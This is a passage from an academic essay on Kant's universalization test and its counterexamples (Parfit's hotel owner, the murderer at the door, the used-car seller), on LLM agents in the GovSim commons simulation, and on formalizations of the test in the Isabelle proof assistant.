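The formula describes how some people judge, so a high score could reflect a widespread mistake. Awad and colleagues likewise say that their own study concerns what people think is right or wrong, not what *is*.

A marker who still wants to use the formula has to choose a utility function, and that choice reintroduces ethical disagreement. In the used-car case, if $U$ simply adds up money, the seller's gain from silence cancels the buyer's loss. A marker who thinks gains from deception shouldn't count will choose a different $U$.

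Even the first silent seller harms a buyer, so the case isn't a pure threshold problem either. But it does contain a threshold, because if enough sellers hide faults, buyers will start paying for inspections they could have done without. Whether $n$ is large enough for that depends on why most sellers now disclose faults. If they would like to keep quiet but feel they shouldn't, $n$ is large and silence scores badly. Silence scores much better if they would disclose faults anyway, because $n$ is then small. This difference doesn't affect the result of Kant's test, because in his universalized world every such seller keeps quiet.

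Tailored maxims can get past the formula, as they can Kant's test, because they make $n$ small. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the principle to universalize.

The formula also compares only two worlds, one where everybody is free to act and one where nobody is. With ten interested people and room for seven hooks, it counts acting as wrong for all ten, though they could share seven hooks by rota. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* lists a different question that would lead to the rota: "What would we agree to do, if we could negotiate?" *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI systems use universalization as an approximation to such a negotiation that takes little computation. The paper acknowledges that universalization assumes in advance a single policy that everyone would follow and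 the standard by which they would accept it.

### Language models that share a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on language models in *Cooperate or Collapse*. They built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

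Most of the 15 models emptied the lake almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, lasted the full year in 53% of its runs across the fishing scenario and two equivalent ones about grazing sheep and polluting a river. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Average survival rose by four months.

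| Average months survived (of 12) | Fishing | Fishing, with reminder | Grazing | Grazing, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1 | 12 | 1 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 8 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

Piatti and colleagues call this universalization-based reasoning, but the agents didn't have to work out the sustainable limit, because the simulation had already calculated it and the reminder stated it. The comparison agents got no extra sentence, so the limit alone might have helped as much as the thought of everyone exceeding it. Llama-3-70B's results are also a reason not to read much into the average, because the reminder saved its lake but didn't help its pasture, although the mathematics is the same for both.

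In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the reminder and 12 with it, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo lasted the full year without it. They also reversed the task, so that housemates had to clear rubbish instead of catching fish. Eight of 11 models survived the full year in every run of this version without the reminder. These models are now old, and their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

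Most later work does not use the reminder. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents at the lake write their own rules as short programs and vote on them. They often propose rules that would save the group and then vote them down. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses fine-tuning, with a "Kantian morality" weight that sets how much an agent's choice depends on what would happen if the other player made the same choice.

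Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, built universalization into a learning algorithm. Each agent keeps a value for every action, meaning roughly "how well I do if we all do this", and updates it only on turns when all the agents happen to have chosen the same action. It learns to pick the action $a^*$ for which

$$r(a^*, \dots, a^*) \ge r(a, \dots, a) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

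where $r$ is the agent's own long-run reward. With up to 200 agents, this kept the fish alive and the catches equal. An agent that cheats can still exploit the others, and the method needs a game in which all the players are interchangeable.

Kant-Q universalizes the act itself, so it brings the dentist problem back. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, found a similar problem in identical language-model agents that had to collect coloured balls without talking to each other. Some balls could be taken only by one agent acting alone. The agents reasoned alike, so they reached for the same ball and got nothing, then corrected themselves in the same way and collided again. Asking which ball *everyone* should reach for would not have helped them. They did much better when they used their assigned roles, such as leader and follower, to divide up the balls.

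## Wrong acts that pass and innocent acts that fail

Imagining that everyone acts on a maxim is a good way to judge some acts and a bad way to judge others. In his lectures *What We Could Rationally Will*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (2002) says that Kant's formula works best when many people can act on the maxim, when each act has about the same effects however many people do it, and when those effects fall on people roughly at random, so that anyone who does the act could as easily suffer from it. Much ordinary cheating meets these conditions. Overfishing does too, and Parfit thinks the formula handles it much better than the Golden Rule does, because no single catch noticeably hurts anyone.

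In most of the cases below where a wrong act passes the test, its maxim breaks one of these conditions. The innocent acts that fail are mostly ones that succeed because other people act differently.

Parfit's version of the test differs a little from Korsgaard's. He considers whether a person could rationally will that everyone accept the maxim and act on it, and he generally assumes that nobody can rationally will what would be worse for himself. Like Korsgaard, he excludes moral reasons when judging what a person can rationally will. Some of his counterexamples work only against his version.

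### Driving on the left

The maxim "When I want to drive somewhere, I will drive on the left, in order to arrive safely" passes both of Kant's checks, because if everyone drove on the left, everyone would arrive safely. But a driver who acts on it in Chicago, where everyone else drives on the right, will probably kill somebody.

Forschler, in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”*, uses this example and two others like it. One is absolute pacifism, which works perfectly if everyone adopts it but may invite disaster if only some people do. (A marker who is a pacifist won't count that pass as an error.) The other is the maxim of giving exactly one's share of the help somebody needs. Suppose ten neighbours could each give £100 towards a £1,000 operation. If all ten follow the maxim, the patient has the operation. If only one does, the patient goes without it, even if that neighbour could easily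 have paid the whole bill.

These maxims violate Parfit's condition about numbers, because the harm disappears once everyone joins in. Forschler traces the mistake to a change of circumstances. The driver wants to know whether he may do A in circumstances C, but the test assesses doing A when C holds and everybody else is doing A too.

The obvious repair is to reword the maxim as "I will drive on whichever side other people use." Kantians have told Forschler that nobody would act on the left-hand maxim anyway, since people follow the local convention. He agrees, but says this correction comes from common sense, because the formula gave nobody a reason to make it. A maxim's author has a reason to look for a missing qualification only when the maxim fails, so an overseer is less likely to notice a wrong act that passes than an innocent act that fails.

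### Killing on six sixes

Forschler's other type of false positive involves maxims that make people's ends harder, but not impossible, to achieve. His example is roughly, "Every morning I will roll six dice, and if they all show six, I will kill someone that day, provided I gain by it."

The chance of rolling six sixes is 1 in 46,656. In a world of eight billion people, about 171,000 would roll them each day. If they all found a profitable victim, they would kill about 63 million people a year, which is about as many as now die from all causes. But each person would still have roughly a two-in-three chance of escaping murder for 50 years. A killer could usually expect to keep what he gained, so universal killing on these terms doesn't reliably defeat his purpose. It also doesn't make any of his other ends impossible. If a contradiction requires impossibility, the maxim passes both checks.

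Parfit argues that the maxims of ordinary wrongdoers can also pass the test. Most liars act on "Lie when that would benefit me", not "Always lie". If everybody lied only when it benefited them, most statements would still be true, because people usually have more to gain from telling the truth. Some lies would therefore still be believed. Parfit says much the same about stealing, and concludes that the false promise is unusual among Kant's examples because universal abuse might destroy the practice of promising. Killing is also a hard case, because it is a natural act and doesn't depend on a practice. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* adds that even when the practical reading condemns murder, it does so because murderers couldn't enjoy their gains securely, which seems to misdescribe what is wrong with murder.

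Parfit rejects a looser version of the test, in which a maxim fails if universal acceptance would greatly reduce the number of people who could succeed in acting on it. This version would rule out the maxims of more liars, but also those of people who buy only second-hand books or give surprise parties.

Forschler replaces the formula instead. He starts from moral supervenience, the principle, which Hare also relied on, that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Write $W$ for "I can rationally will that" and $Mx$ for "person $x$ follows maxim $M$". Kant's formula requires

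$$W(\forall x\; Mx),$$

where $x$ ranges over everyone in a single world. Forschler requires

$$\forall x\; W(Mx),$$

where $x$ ranges over every possible agent in every possible world. These worlds include Chicago, where other drivers keep right, so the left-hand maxim fails. They also include the world in which everyone makes false promises. Forschler's test is therefore stricter than going through the borrowers one at a time in the actual world, and he argues that any maxim that fails Kant's formula will fail his test as well.

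Forschler also replaces impossibility with probability. Willing something that makes my ends less likely to succeed is irrational in proportion to how much it lowers their chances, and impossibility is the extreme case. The dice maxim now fails, since each additional person who follows it makes it a little more likely that someone will kill me. Forschler thinks that Kantians have relied on probability all along without admitting it, because even in a world of universal false promising, a lender might believe the borrower if lenders were extremely stupid or a cosmic ray struck one of them in the brain.

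I think this repair catches the right cases, but it would be a lot of work for a marker to use. He has to imagine several worlds rather than one, estimate how the maxim affects people's ends when one person follows it, when half the population does and when everybody does, and then decide how much each world counts. Forschler also accepts that his test may turn Kant's ethics into a kind of consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide whether acts are right, and a Kantian marker may not want that.

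### Rare acts and high stakes

*Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (Hoesch and Sticker, 2021) discusses Parfit's example of a thief who steals only from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief can happily will this as a law because he will never be its victim. Hoesch and Sticker exclude this tailored maxim by allowing only morally relevant features into a maxim.

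Some wrong acts are rare even when their maxims are not tailored. *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* (2012), a blog post on an early draft of Parfit's book *On What Matters*, mentions Parfit's case of a man who lets someone else be punished for his crime. The man's maxim might be "When the police have arrested someone else for my crime, I will keep quiet, in order to stay out of prison." Every detail in it is morally relevant, so Hoesch and Sticker's rule does not affect it. The maxim passes Parfit's version of the test because the guilty man gains years of freedom and, even if every criminal did the same, would run only a small risk of going to prison for somebody else's crime.

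According to the post, Parfit never runs Kant's own two checks on this case. The complaint is fair, but running them doesn't help much. Courts already expect guilty people to keep quiet, so universal silence wouldn't stop the man from achieving his goal. At the second check, a Kantian can say that every rational person wants to be safe from wrongful punishment. But the law makes him only slightly less safe, so the marker faces the problem of the dice again.

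Parfit's high-stakes objection concerns people who stand to gain so much from an act that they could accept everyone's doing it. Suppose a man will die tonight unless he steals another patient's only dose of a drug. Even if universal theft gave him a one-in-ten chance of losing his own medicine later, he would be better off under that law than dead. The post replies that Kant's test ignores how much the agent stands to gain. This is true of the first check, which the man may well fail because hospitals would lock up their drugs if every desperate patient stole. The stakes are harder to ignore at the second check, which depends on whether a man who would otherwise die tonight can rationally object to a risk he would face later.

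Hare's test handles both cases more easily. The thief has to imagine that he is the patient whose dose he is taking, so it doesn't matter how unlikely he is to lose his own medicine.

### The hotel owner

Parfit's most serious example of a wrong act that passes is that of a white hotel owner in the age of segregation. His maxim is something like "When a black traveller asks for a room, I will turn him away, in order to keep my hotel white." He already lives in a world where every hotel owner does this, and his hotel stays white, so the maxim passes the first check. It seems to pass the second as well, because he is not black, so nobody will ever turn him away for being black, and the practice defeats none of his purposes.

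Korsgaard reads Kant's test as a way to identify people who make exceptions of themselves. The hotel owner makes no exception of himself, because everyone in his position already acts as he does. Parfit called this problem the impartiality objection in 2002 and later wrote of "non-reversibility", since the victims can't do the same thing to those who harm them. He extends the objection to slave-owners, men who treat women as inferior and rich people who give nothing to the poor. These acts break the condition that harm must fall on people roughly at random.

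Rewording the maxim doesn't reliably help. If the owner's policy is to exclude people of *other* races, then black hotel owners would exclude him too, but this hardly affects him if they own few hotels. Similarly, rich people can happily will that nobody give anything to people in the opposite financial position, because the poor have nothing to give them.

*Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* proposes the broader maxim of taking advantage of whatever makes others more vulnerable than oneself. Nearly everyone is vulnerable to somebody, so nearly everyone has a reason to reject that maxim as a law. This is a good argument against the maxim, but the hotel owner may not hold that maxim, and a marker who attributes it to him probably chose it because it fails the test.

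Under Hare's test, the owner has to say whether he would prescribe being turned away himself if he were the black traveller, with that traveller's preferences. Unless he is a fanatic, he can't prescribe it. He can't object that he will never be black, because the test concerns only an imagined case. The marker has to insist on the full reversal, because a racist who imagines arriving at a black-owned hotel as his white self has not taken the traveller's place.

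Hare's later version can still go wrong here, because it adds preferences up. Suppose the traveller's preference for the room has a strength of 5 and the owner's preference against giving it to him has a strength of 2. The sum for exclusion is 2 − 5 = −3, so the owner ought to let him in. If 40 white guests also object, each with a strength of 0.1, the sum rises to 1 and the test favours exclusion. To avoid this result, a marker would have to leave out the guests' racist preferences, but the arithmetic provides no basis for doing so.

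Several philosophers have tried to add the missing impartiality to Kant's formula. Thomas Nagel has the agent imagine that he will be in everyone's position. John Rawls has him choose without knowing who he is, and T. M. Scanlon replaces what *he* could will with what *everyone* could will. All three offered their versions as readings of Kant, but Parfit considers them revisions. He counts nearly twenty statements of the formula in Kant's writings, and none mentions what everyone could will.

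Parfit prefers a version of Scanlon's repair, on which people ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Black travellers could not rationally will the acceptance of a principle that excludes them, so the owner's maxim fails. The drawback is that a marker now needs to know what each person has reason to will, and markers disagree about that. Parfit (2017) claims in *Responses* that Kant's formula succeeds once revised in two ways, but only because the revised formula supports rule consequentialism, which tells people to follow the rules that would make things go best.

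### Quiet tennis courts

A woman plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings, when other people are at church, to have the courts to herself. If everyone who wanted a quiet court came then, the courts would be full and her plan would fail. Her maxim therefore has a contradiction in conception on the practical reading, though she has done nothing wrong.

Like the false promise, the tennis player's plan works only because other people act differently. But lenders trust the borrower because other borrowers keep their promises, sometimes against their own interest. The churchgoers aren't giving anything up for the tennis player, and she takes nothing from them. The practical reading doesn't distinguish exploiting other people's restraint from using a court nobody else wants.

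*Discussion of Kant's Cases* reports Allison's reply that the tennis plan is too specific to be a genuine maxim. This answers the version with ten o'clock on Sunday in it, but the woman may have a general policy of visiting popular places when other people don't. That policy fails the test in the same way. So does a lifelong policy of buying only second-hand books, because if nobody bought new ones there would soon be none to buy second-hand.

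Sometimes a failure of this kind is useful because it shows that a maxim is incomplete. One of Parfit's examples is the maxim of always stopping on a narrow road to let an oncoming driver go first. If both drivers follow it, neither ever gets home. Parfit is right that this doesn't make waiting wrong, but the maxim needs the exception "unless the other driver is waiting too."

Richard McCarty turns this kind of repair into a general method in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative*. He sorts the supposed false negatives into three groups and treats each differently, either by wording the maxim properly or by running the test properly. Korsgaard's answer about helping the poor is an example of running the test properly. The tennis player's maxim needs better wording. If her maxim is to play on Sunday mornings *as long as the courts are quiet then*, everyone can follow it. People who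 go home because the courts are full haven't abandoned the maxim, since its condition no longer holds.

### A proviso for the car seller

The man with the faulty car is a good test of McCarty's claim that appropriate clauses create no false positives elsewhere, because his maxim of silence failed in an honest market. Suppose he adds a clause:

> When I am selling a car with a hidden fault, the buyer has not asked about faults, and at least nine in ten other owners of faulty cars tell their buyers, I will say nothing, in order to get the price that silent sellers get now.

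In the universalized world, owners of faulty cars would fall silent until about one in ten was keeping quiet. The rest would disclose the fault, because the condition would no longer hold for them. Buyers would know this, but on the earlier figures a silent seller's car would still have only about a 3% chance of a hidden fault, so the seller would get about £5,935, just as he does today. The maxim passes, although each silent seller still costs a buyer about £1,935. If that silence was wrong before, the clause has turned a correct fail into a false positive.

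McCarty could answer that this clause is not *appropriate*, but it has the same form as the saver's condition that the bank can still pay everyone else. The most obvious difference is that the seller's silence hurts someone, while the saver's withdrawal doesn't. A marker who relies on that difference has judged the two acts before testing the maxims.

O'Neill's requirement to test the maxim a person really acts on gives a better answer. The tennis player would stay at home if the courts filled up. Most silent sellers would not start talking about their gearboxes when other sellers stopped, so the clause isn't part of their maxim. An overseer can check an AI adviser for this by changing the number of honest sellers in the question and seeing whether the advice changes. A seller whose silence really did depend on that number would still pass.

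Forschler notes that Herman rejected conditional clauses because they seem to let free-riders pass as easily as people who are merely coordinating. Forschler's probability test separates the two. People who look for quiet courts do little harm to anyone else's plans, however many of them there are, but each additional silent seller makes buyers less likely to get what they pay for.

### The murderer at the door

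A murderer comes to a house and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Kant argued in a 1797 essay that the householder must not lie to him. Most people think the householder may lie, and many think he must.

The maxim is "When a murderer asks me where his victim is, I will lie to save the victim." If everyone did this and everyone knew it, the murderer would ignore the answer, and the lie would save nobody. So the maxim seems to fail for the same reason as the false promise.

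Korsgaard argued in a 1986 paper that the lie does pass the test. Murderers don't usually announce themselves, so this one probably assumes that the householder takes him for an ordinary visitor. He would therefore believe the answer even in a world where everyone lied to known murderers.

Parfit gives a version in which the killers don't hide what they want. A German civilian during the war lies to the police to help Jews escape. The police believe him because most civilians think it wrong to lie to the police. Parfit supposes that if everyone thought such lies permissible, the police would stop believing civilians and nobody could help anyone in this way. The lie then fails the test. It differs from the false promise only in the liar's aim, which the test doesn't take into account. Parfit's case of someone who assassinates a tyrant has the same structure, since the assassin succeeds because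 the bodyguards rely on the public's belief that killing rulers is wrong.

The result also depends on whether the police have enough officers to search every house, which has nothing to do with whether the civilian may lie. People who are hiding nobody also tell the police that there is nobody in the house. If everyone who *was* hiding someone said the same, the police would learn nothing from the answer and would have to search every house to find anyone. If they could do so, the lie would be useless and the maxim would fail. Otherwise, the lie would still protect people and the maxim would pass.

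The maxim already includes the purpose of the lie, so adding it doesn't help. A marker could make an exception for deceiving people who are doing wrong, but he would need to know what counts as doing wrong. Hare's test gives the ordinary answer without an exception, as long as the victim's wish to live is stronger than the murderer's wish to kill him.

The opposite maxim, "Never lie", also fails. Parfit points out that Kant could not rationally have willed that nobody ever lie, even to save a life. A marker who finds that a maxim and its opposite both fail should check how he has worded them.

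### The egoist who pays his debts

"Never lie" raises a further problem. Kant presumably acted on this maxim whenever he told the truth, so if acting on a failed maxim is always wrong, he did wrong every time. Parfit's other example is an egoist whose only maxim is "Do whatever would be best for me." He can't will that everyone else live by it, since other people's egoism would be bad for him. So he acts on a failed maxim even when he pays a debt to protect his reputation or rescues a drowning child in the hope of a reward.

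Parfit calls these maxims "mixed", because acting on them is sometimes wrong and sometimes not. He proposes dropping maxims and instead testing what the person is intentionally doing, which in the egoist's case is paying a debt or saving a child.

Hoesch and Sticker want to keep maxims, because a person's policies show what he would do in other circumstances. Parfit says the egoist does not act wrongly in any sense when he takes medicine for a cold. Hoesch and Sticker reply that he would still take it if a dying stranger needed it, and that this is a fault in how he acts even when no stranger is there. They therefore judge the act separately from the maxim. An act is permissible if a person *could* do it on at least one permissible maxim, and a permissible maxim may mention only morally relevant features. Without that restriction, the strawberry maxim would permit stealing a wallet.

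An overseer can use this distinction when checking an AI's advice. Suppose an AI tells the seller to mention the faulty gearbox because honest sellers get better reviews. The recommended act is fine, since he could do it on a better maxim, but the AI's reason would also support hiding the fault whenever reviews didn't matter. The act and the reason need separate marks, because a single fail would misleadingly suggest that the seller should keep quiet.

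The repair depends on knowing which features are morally relevant. Hoesch and Sticker define these as the features that affect whether we have reason to will some state of affairs, and they accept that anyone applying the formula must already have some view of what is better or worse. Markers face the same difficulty when they write the maxim.

### Signs to look for

| Error | Cause | Warning sign |
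|---|---|---|
| Driving on the left passes | The harm disappears when everyone acts | The act is safe only if others join in |
| Killing on six sixes passes | Ends become less likely, not impossible | The maxim applies only now and then, or by chance |
| Letting someone else go to prison passes | The agent gains a lot and risks little | The situation is rare and the stakes are high |
| Excluding black travellers passes | The harm never reaches the agent | The agent belongs to a group the act can't hurt |
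| Sunday tennis fails | The plan needs other people to do something else | Nobody can name a victim |
| Lying to the murderer fails | The lie depends on trust, whatever its purpose | The person deceived is doing wrong |
| The egoist's debt payment fails | One maxim covers good and bad acts | The maxim is very broad |

Several of these signs require some moral knowledge. A marker can count how many people a maxim applies to without moral knowledge, but he needs it to recognize that the man at the door is doing wrong.

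Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from errors like these. Allen Wood concludes that Kant's formula is not a decision procedure, a method that gives the right verdict on any maxim. McCarty thinks that the supposed false negatives come from badly worded maxims or badly run tests, and that they disappear when the test is used correctly. The tennis player and the drivers on the narrow road support McCarty. The German civilian is much harder for him to explain, and the car seller's proviso shows that a clause that lets an innocent act pass can also let a harmful one pass. Wood's conclusion fits the false positives better, because nobody has a reason to reword a maxim that passes, so better wording can't be relied on to correct the error. For example, the hotel owner's maxim passes, and it is honest, complete and already in general use.

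## Having a machine derive the contradiction

Part of Kant's test is ordinary logic. The marker takes a maxim, supposes that everyone acts on it, adds some facts about the world and tries to derive a contradiction. A computer can do this last step using a proof assistant, a program that accepts a line of a proof only if it follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Many proof assistants can also search for proofs. Somebody still has to supply the maxim and the facts, but a Kantian and a utilitarian who supply the same ones to such a program will get the same answer.

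Moshe Kroy published a partial formalization of Kant's principle in 1976, using a logic of possible worlds. In his version, an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, considers this closer to the Golden Rule than to Kant. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, described three ways for a machine to apply the categorical imperative. It could look for plain inconsistency, deducing actions from facts; use commonsense reasoning, which is nonmonotonic (a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion); or look for coherence, much as people revise a set of beliefs. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that consistency tests may forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The false promiser's maxim doesn't obviously contradict itself, but it conflicts with what lenders would do if everyone adopted it, so the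 machine needs information about lenders.

### Adding Kant's formula to a logic of duty

Singh started from a deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission and evaluates sentences at "worlds", or possible ways for things to be. She added the Formula of Universal Law to it as an axiom in the proof assistant Isabelle, using about 100 lines of code. For a maxim $M = (C, A, G)$ and a person $s$, the main definitions are

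$$\text{will}(M,s) \equiv \forall w\,(C \to A(s))$$

$$\text{effective}(M,s) \equiv \forall w\,(\text{will}(M,s) \leftrightarrow G)$$

$$\text{not universalizable}(M,s) \equiv \forall w\,\big(\forall p\;\text{will}(M,p) \to \neg\,\text{effective}(M,s)\big)$$

where $w$ ranges over worlds and $p$ over people. So a person wills a maxim if he does the act whenever the circumstances hold. The maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when he wills it, and it isn't universalizable if everyone's willing it would make it ineffective. The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that isn't universalizable. This is Korsgaard's practical reading in symbols.

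Singh compared the system with the plain deontic logic and with her own encoding of Kroy's formula, using eight tests drawn from moral intuition and the literature on Kant.

| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to the logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| One person's duty is everyone's duty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duties never contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
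| A duty to do both A and B equals a duty to do A and a duty to do B | No | No | Yes |
| Prohibits acts that are impossible to universalize | No | No | Yes |
| Represents maxims, not just acts | No | No | Yes |
| Can prohibit acts that depend on a practice | No | No | Yes |
| Can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | No | No | Yes |

Singh then tried the system on lies and jokes. Critics of Kant have said that his ban on lying also rules out jokes that involve saying something false. Korsgaard answers that a lie works only if somebody believes it, while a joke doesn't need to be believed. Singh therefore encoded a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires someone to believe it. A joke has the same act, but its goal doesn't require belief. She also assumed that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. The intended argument is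 that universal lying would defeat the liar's goal but not the joker's. Isabelle accepted proofs that lying is prohibited and that joking is permissible.

### Turning a maxim into a universal law

Olson wanted a system that contains no moral rules except Kant's formula. Systems that begin with rules such as "do not harm" require people to list their moral intuitions in advance, and a surgeon who cuts a willing patient breaks that rule until somebody adds an exception. Olson's maxims have only an act and a purpose. He leaves out the circumstances for now because people can tailor them.

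His example is Karli, who plans to make a false promise to Jan in order to get money to travel. A fixed rule turns this into a universal law by replacing names with variables. The agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose become "every", and whatever else the act names becomes "some":

$$\forall a_1\,\big(\text{Wills}(a_1, \text{HasTravelMoney}(a_1)) \to \exists a_2\;\text{Does}(a_1, \text{falsePromise}(a_2))\big)$$

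In English, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The rule automatically removes names, which the ban on names requires people to do by hand, so a maxim about lying to Hildreth Milton Flitcraft becomes one about lying to someone. It keeps descriptions, so if the act is "keep quiet to a retired dentist", the maxim still specifies a retired dentist.

Next comes the test itself. Write $\Gamma$ for the background facts, $UL(M)$ for the universal law and $\bot$ for a contradiction. Then

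$$\text{Perm}(M) \iff \Gamma,\ \text{Wills}(a, UL(M)),\ \text{Wills}(a, M) \nvdash \bot,$$

where $\nvdash$ means "does not allow anyone to derive". A maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from the facts together with the agent's willing both the maxim and its universal law.

For the false promise, Olson supplies three facts:

- Somebody other than Karli wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes it.
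- People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof also uses three principles about willing. Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. Anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. And anyone who acts on a maxim takes the act to be a cause of the purpose. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Since somebody else wants travel money, that law implies that somebody makes a false promise, so Karli wills a world with a false promise in it.
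2. In such a world nobody believes promises to repay, so she wills that as well.
3. Promises that nobody believes don't get anyone travel money. She therefore wills that her own false promise to Jan does not get her the money.
4. Karli also wills her maxim, and so takes the false promise to be a cause of her having the money. She therefore wills that it does get her the money.
5. She has willed a thing and its opposite. That is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

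Every step follows, and none of the three facts is a moral claim. Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone. Unlike Singh, he works through them by hand and does not report running them in a proof assistant.

### One liar is enough

The problem is the third fact, which, read literally, means that a single false promise anywhere stops everyone from believing promises to repay. Real borrowers have certainly lied, and if a marker adds that fact to the list, it follows that no promise to repay gets anybody travel money. An honest borrower means to get the money by making a promise she will keep, so she wills that her promise will work. But she also wills whatever follows from her maxim and the facts, including that her promise won't work. Her maxim therefore fails too, for reasons that have nothing to do with universalizing it.

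Olson grants that promising survives occasional lapses, and that the logic needs words such as "few" and "most", which the standard "every" and "some" can't express. A better premise would be that people believe promises as long as *most* borrowers keep them. But then one other person who wants travel money is no longer enough to derive the contradiction, and somebody has to find out how many borrowers want it and how much lying lenders will tolerate. The used-car example has the same problem. In the honest market, a tenth of the owners of faulty cars already keep quiet and a silent seller still gets about £5,935, so the premise "Buyers trust silence only if nobody abuses it" is false, although a marker working with "every" and "some" might well write it.

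The murder proof assumes that some other person wants to be hired over Karli. Olson justifies this by saying that Karli can never be certain there is no such person, which is a weaker claim. A surgeon can never be completely certain that nobody has contaminated her instruments. If that entitled a marker to add the premise that somebody has, cutting the patient would no longer be a way to save his life, and the surgeon's maxim would fail. Olson also writes secure possession of the job into Karli's purpose by hand. Korsgaard argued that wanting the job includes this, but the proof doesn't work unless someone adds it.

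In the proof about helping, Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without someone else's help. If the maxim were a universal law, nobody would help Karli, so she would not be alive to will anything, and the maxim fails. His system counts an act as obligatory for a purpose if *omitting* it for that purpose is impermissible. It therefore derives the strange result that Karli must help somebody in order to have time for leisure.

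Kahn's objection to getting positive duties out of forbidden maxims applies to this definition. A simpler objection is that nobody thinks we owe people help for the sake of our own free time. The conclusion is also unstable. Anyone who acts on the maxim of helping *for the sake of leisure* takes helping to be a cause of leisure, but helping generally uses leisure up. If a marker adds the fact that helping brings Karli no leisure, this maxim fails as well, and the system would forbid what it requires.

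### Premises that the proof never used

Isabelle scripts name the premises used at each step, so a reader can see which ones a conclusion depends on. In Singh's script for lying, the steps use the three-part form of the maxim, the assumption that it is well formed and the assumption that its circumstances hold. No step uses the premise that the maxim is a lie or the premise about trust, so the script does not reproduce the argument about trust.

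The explanation is in the definition of "well formed". Singh introduced it to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", which had made the axiom inconsistent. The condition is

$$\forall w\,\big(\neg(C \to G) \wedge \neg(C \to A(s))\big).$$

In standard logic, $C \to G$ is false only where $C$ is true and $G$ is false. A maxim therefore meets the condition only if, in every world, its circumstances hold, its goal does not come about and the agent does not do the act. But if the agent never does the act, there is no world in which everybody wills the maxim. The statement "In every world where everybody wills it, it is ineffective" is then vacuously true, just as "All my yachts are blue" is true when said by someone who has no yachts. The maxim so counts as not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

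This applies to every well-formed maxim, including maxims about jokes. The proof about joking also assumes that its maxim is well formed, so the axiom implies that the joke is prohibited, while the proof concludes that it is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the proof's assumptions contradict the axiom, and anything follows from a contradiction.

Singh did check that the axiom was consistent with the underlying logic, but that check didn't include the assumptions about a particular joke. The eight tests didn't reveal the problem either. Several check whether the system can prohibit something, but none checks whether it can permit an innocent act.

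The condition was presumably meant to say that the circumstances don't *guarantee* the goal or the act, so that in *some* world the circumstances hold without them. This change is easy to write, but somebody would have to rerun the proofs to see whether the axiom stays consistent and whether the premise about trust is then enough to condemn lying.

Singh's other example is the lie to the murderer at the door, which Isabelle also proved permissible. Singh notes in the script that her common-sense premises were not strong enough to produce a prohibition, and that the proof doesn't use them. The two premises it uses are that the *murderer's* maxim is well formed and that he is at the door in every world, neither of which mentions the lie.

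If we repair the definition and accept her explanation, the lie is permissible because nobody supplied the premise that would forbid it, namely that the murderer knows the householder has recognized him. Her premises already state that a person who expects others to be in the maxim's circumstances will expect them to act on a universal maxim, and that nobody believes what he takes to be a lie. With the missing premise added, it follows that the murderer won't believe the answer, so the lie can't protect the victim. Korsgaard set that version of the case aside, and whether the machine permits the lie depends on whether its user also leaves the premise out.

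### What a pass amounts to

In standard logic, extra premises never spoil a proof:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \bot, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \{\varphi\} \vdash \bot \text{ for any sentence } \varphi.$$

Adding facts therefore cannot reverse a fail; only withdrawing a premise can. A pass in Olson's system means only that no contradiction has been proved, so a new fact may reverse it. In the earlier terms for errors, a missing premise tends to produce false positives, and a false premise, such as the one about a single liar, can produce false negatives.

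A fail is easier for an overseer to check than a pass, because only a fail comes with a list of premises. She can go through them one at a time, asking whether each is true and whether the proof needed it. A pass may mean that the maxim is fine, that nobody included a premise about lenders that would have led to a contradiction, or that the program stopped searching before it found one. No program can determine in every case whether a contradiction follows in Olson's logic, because that logic contains all of first-order logic.

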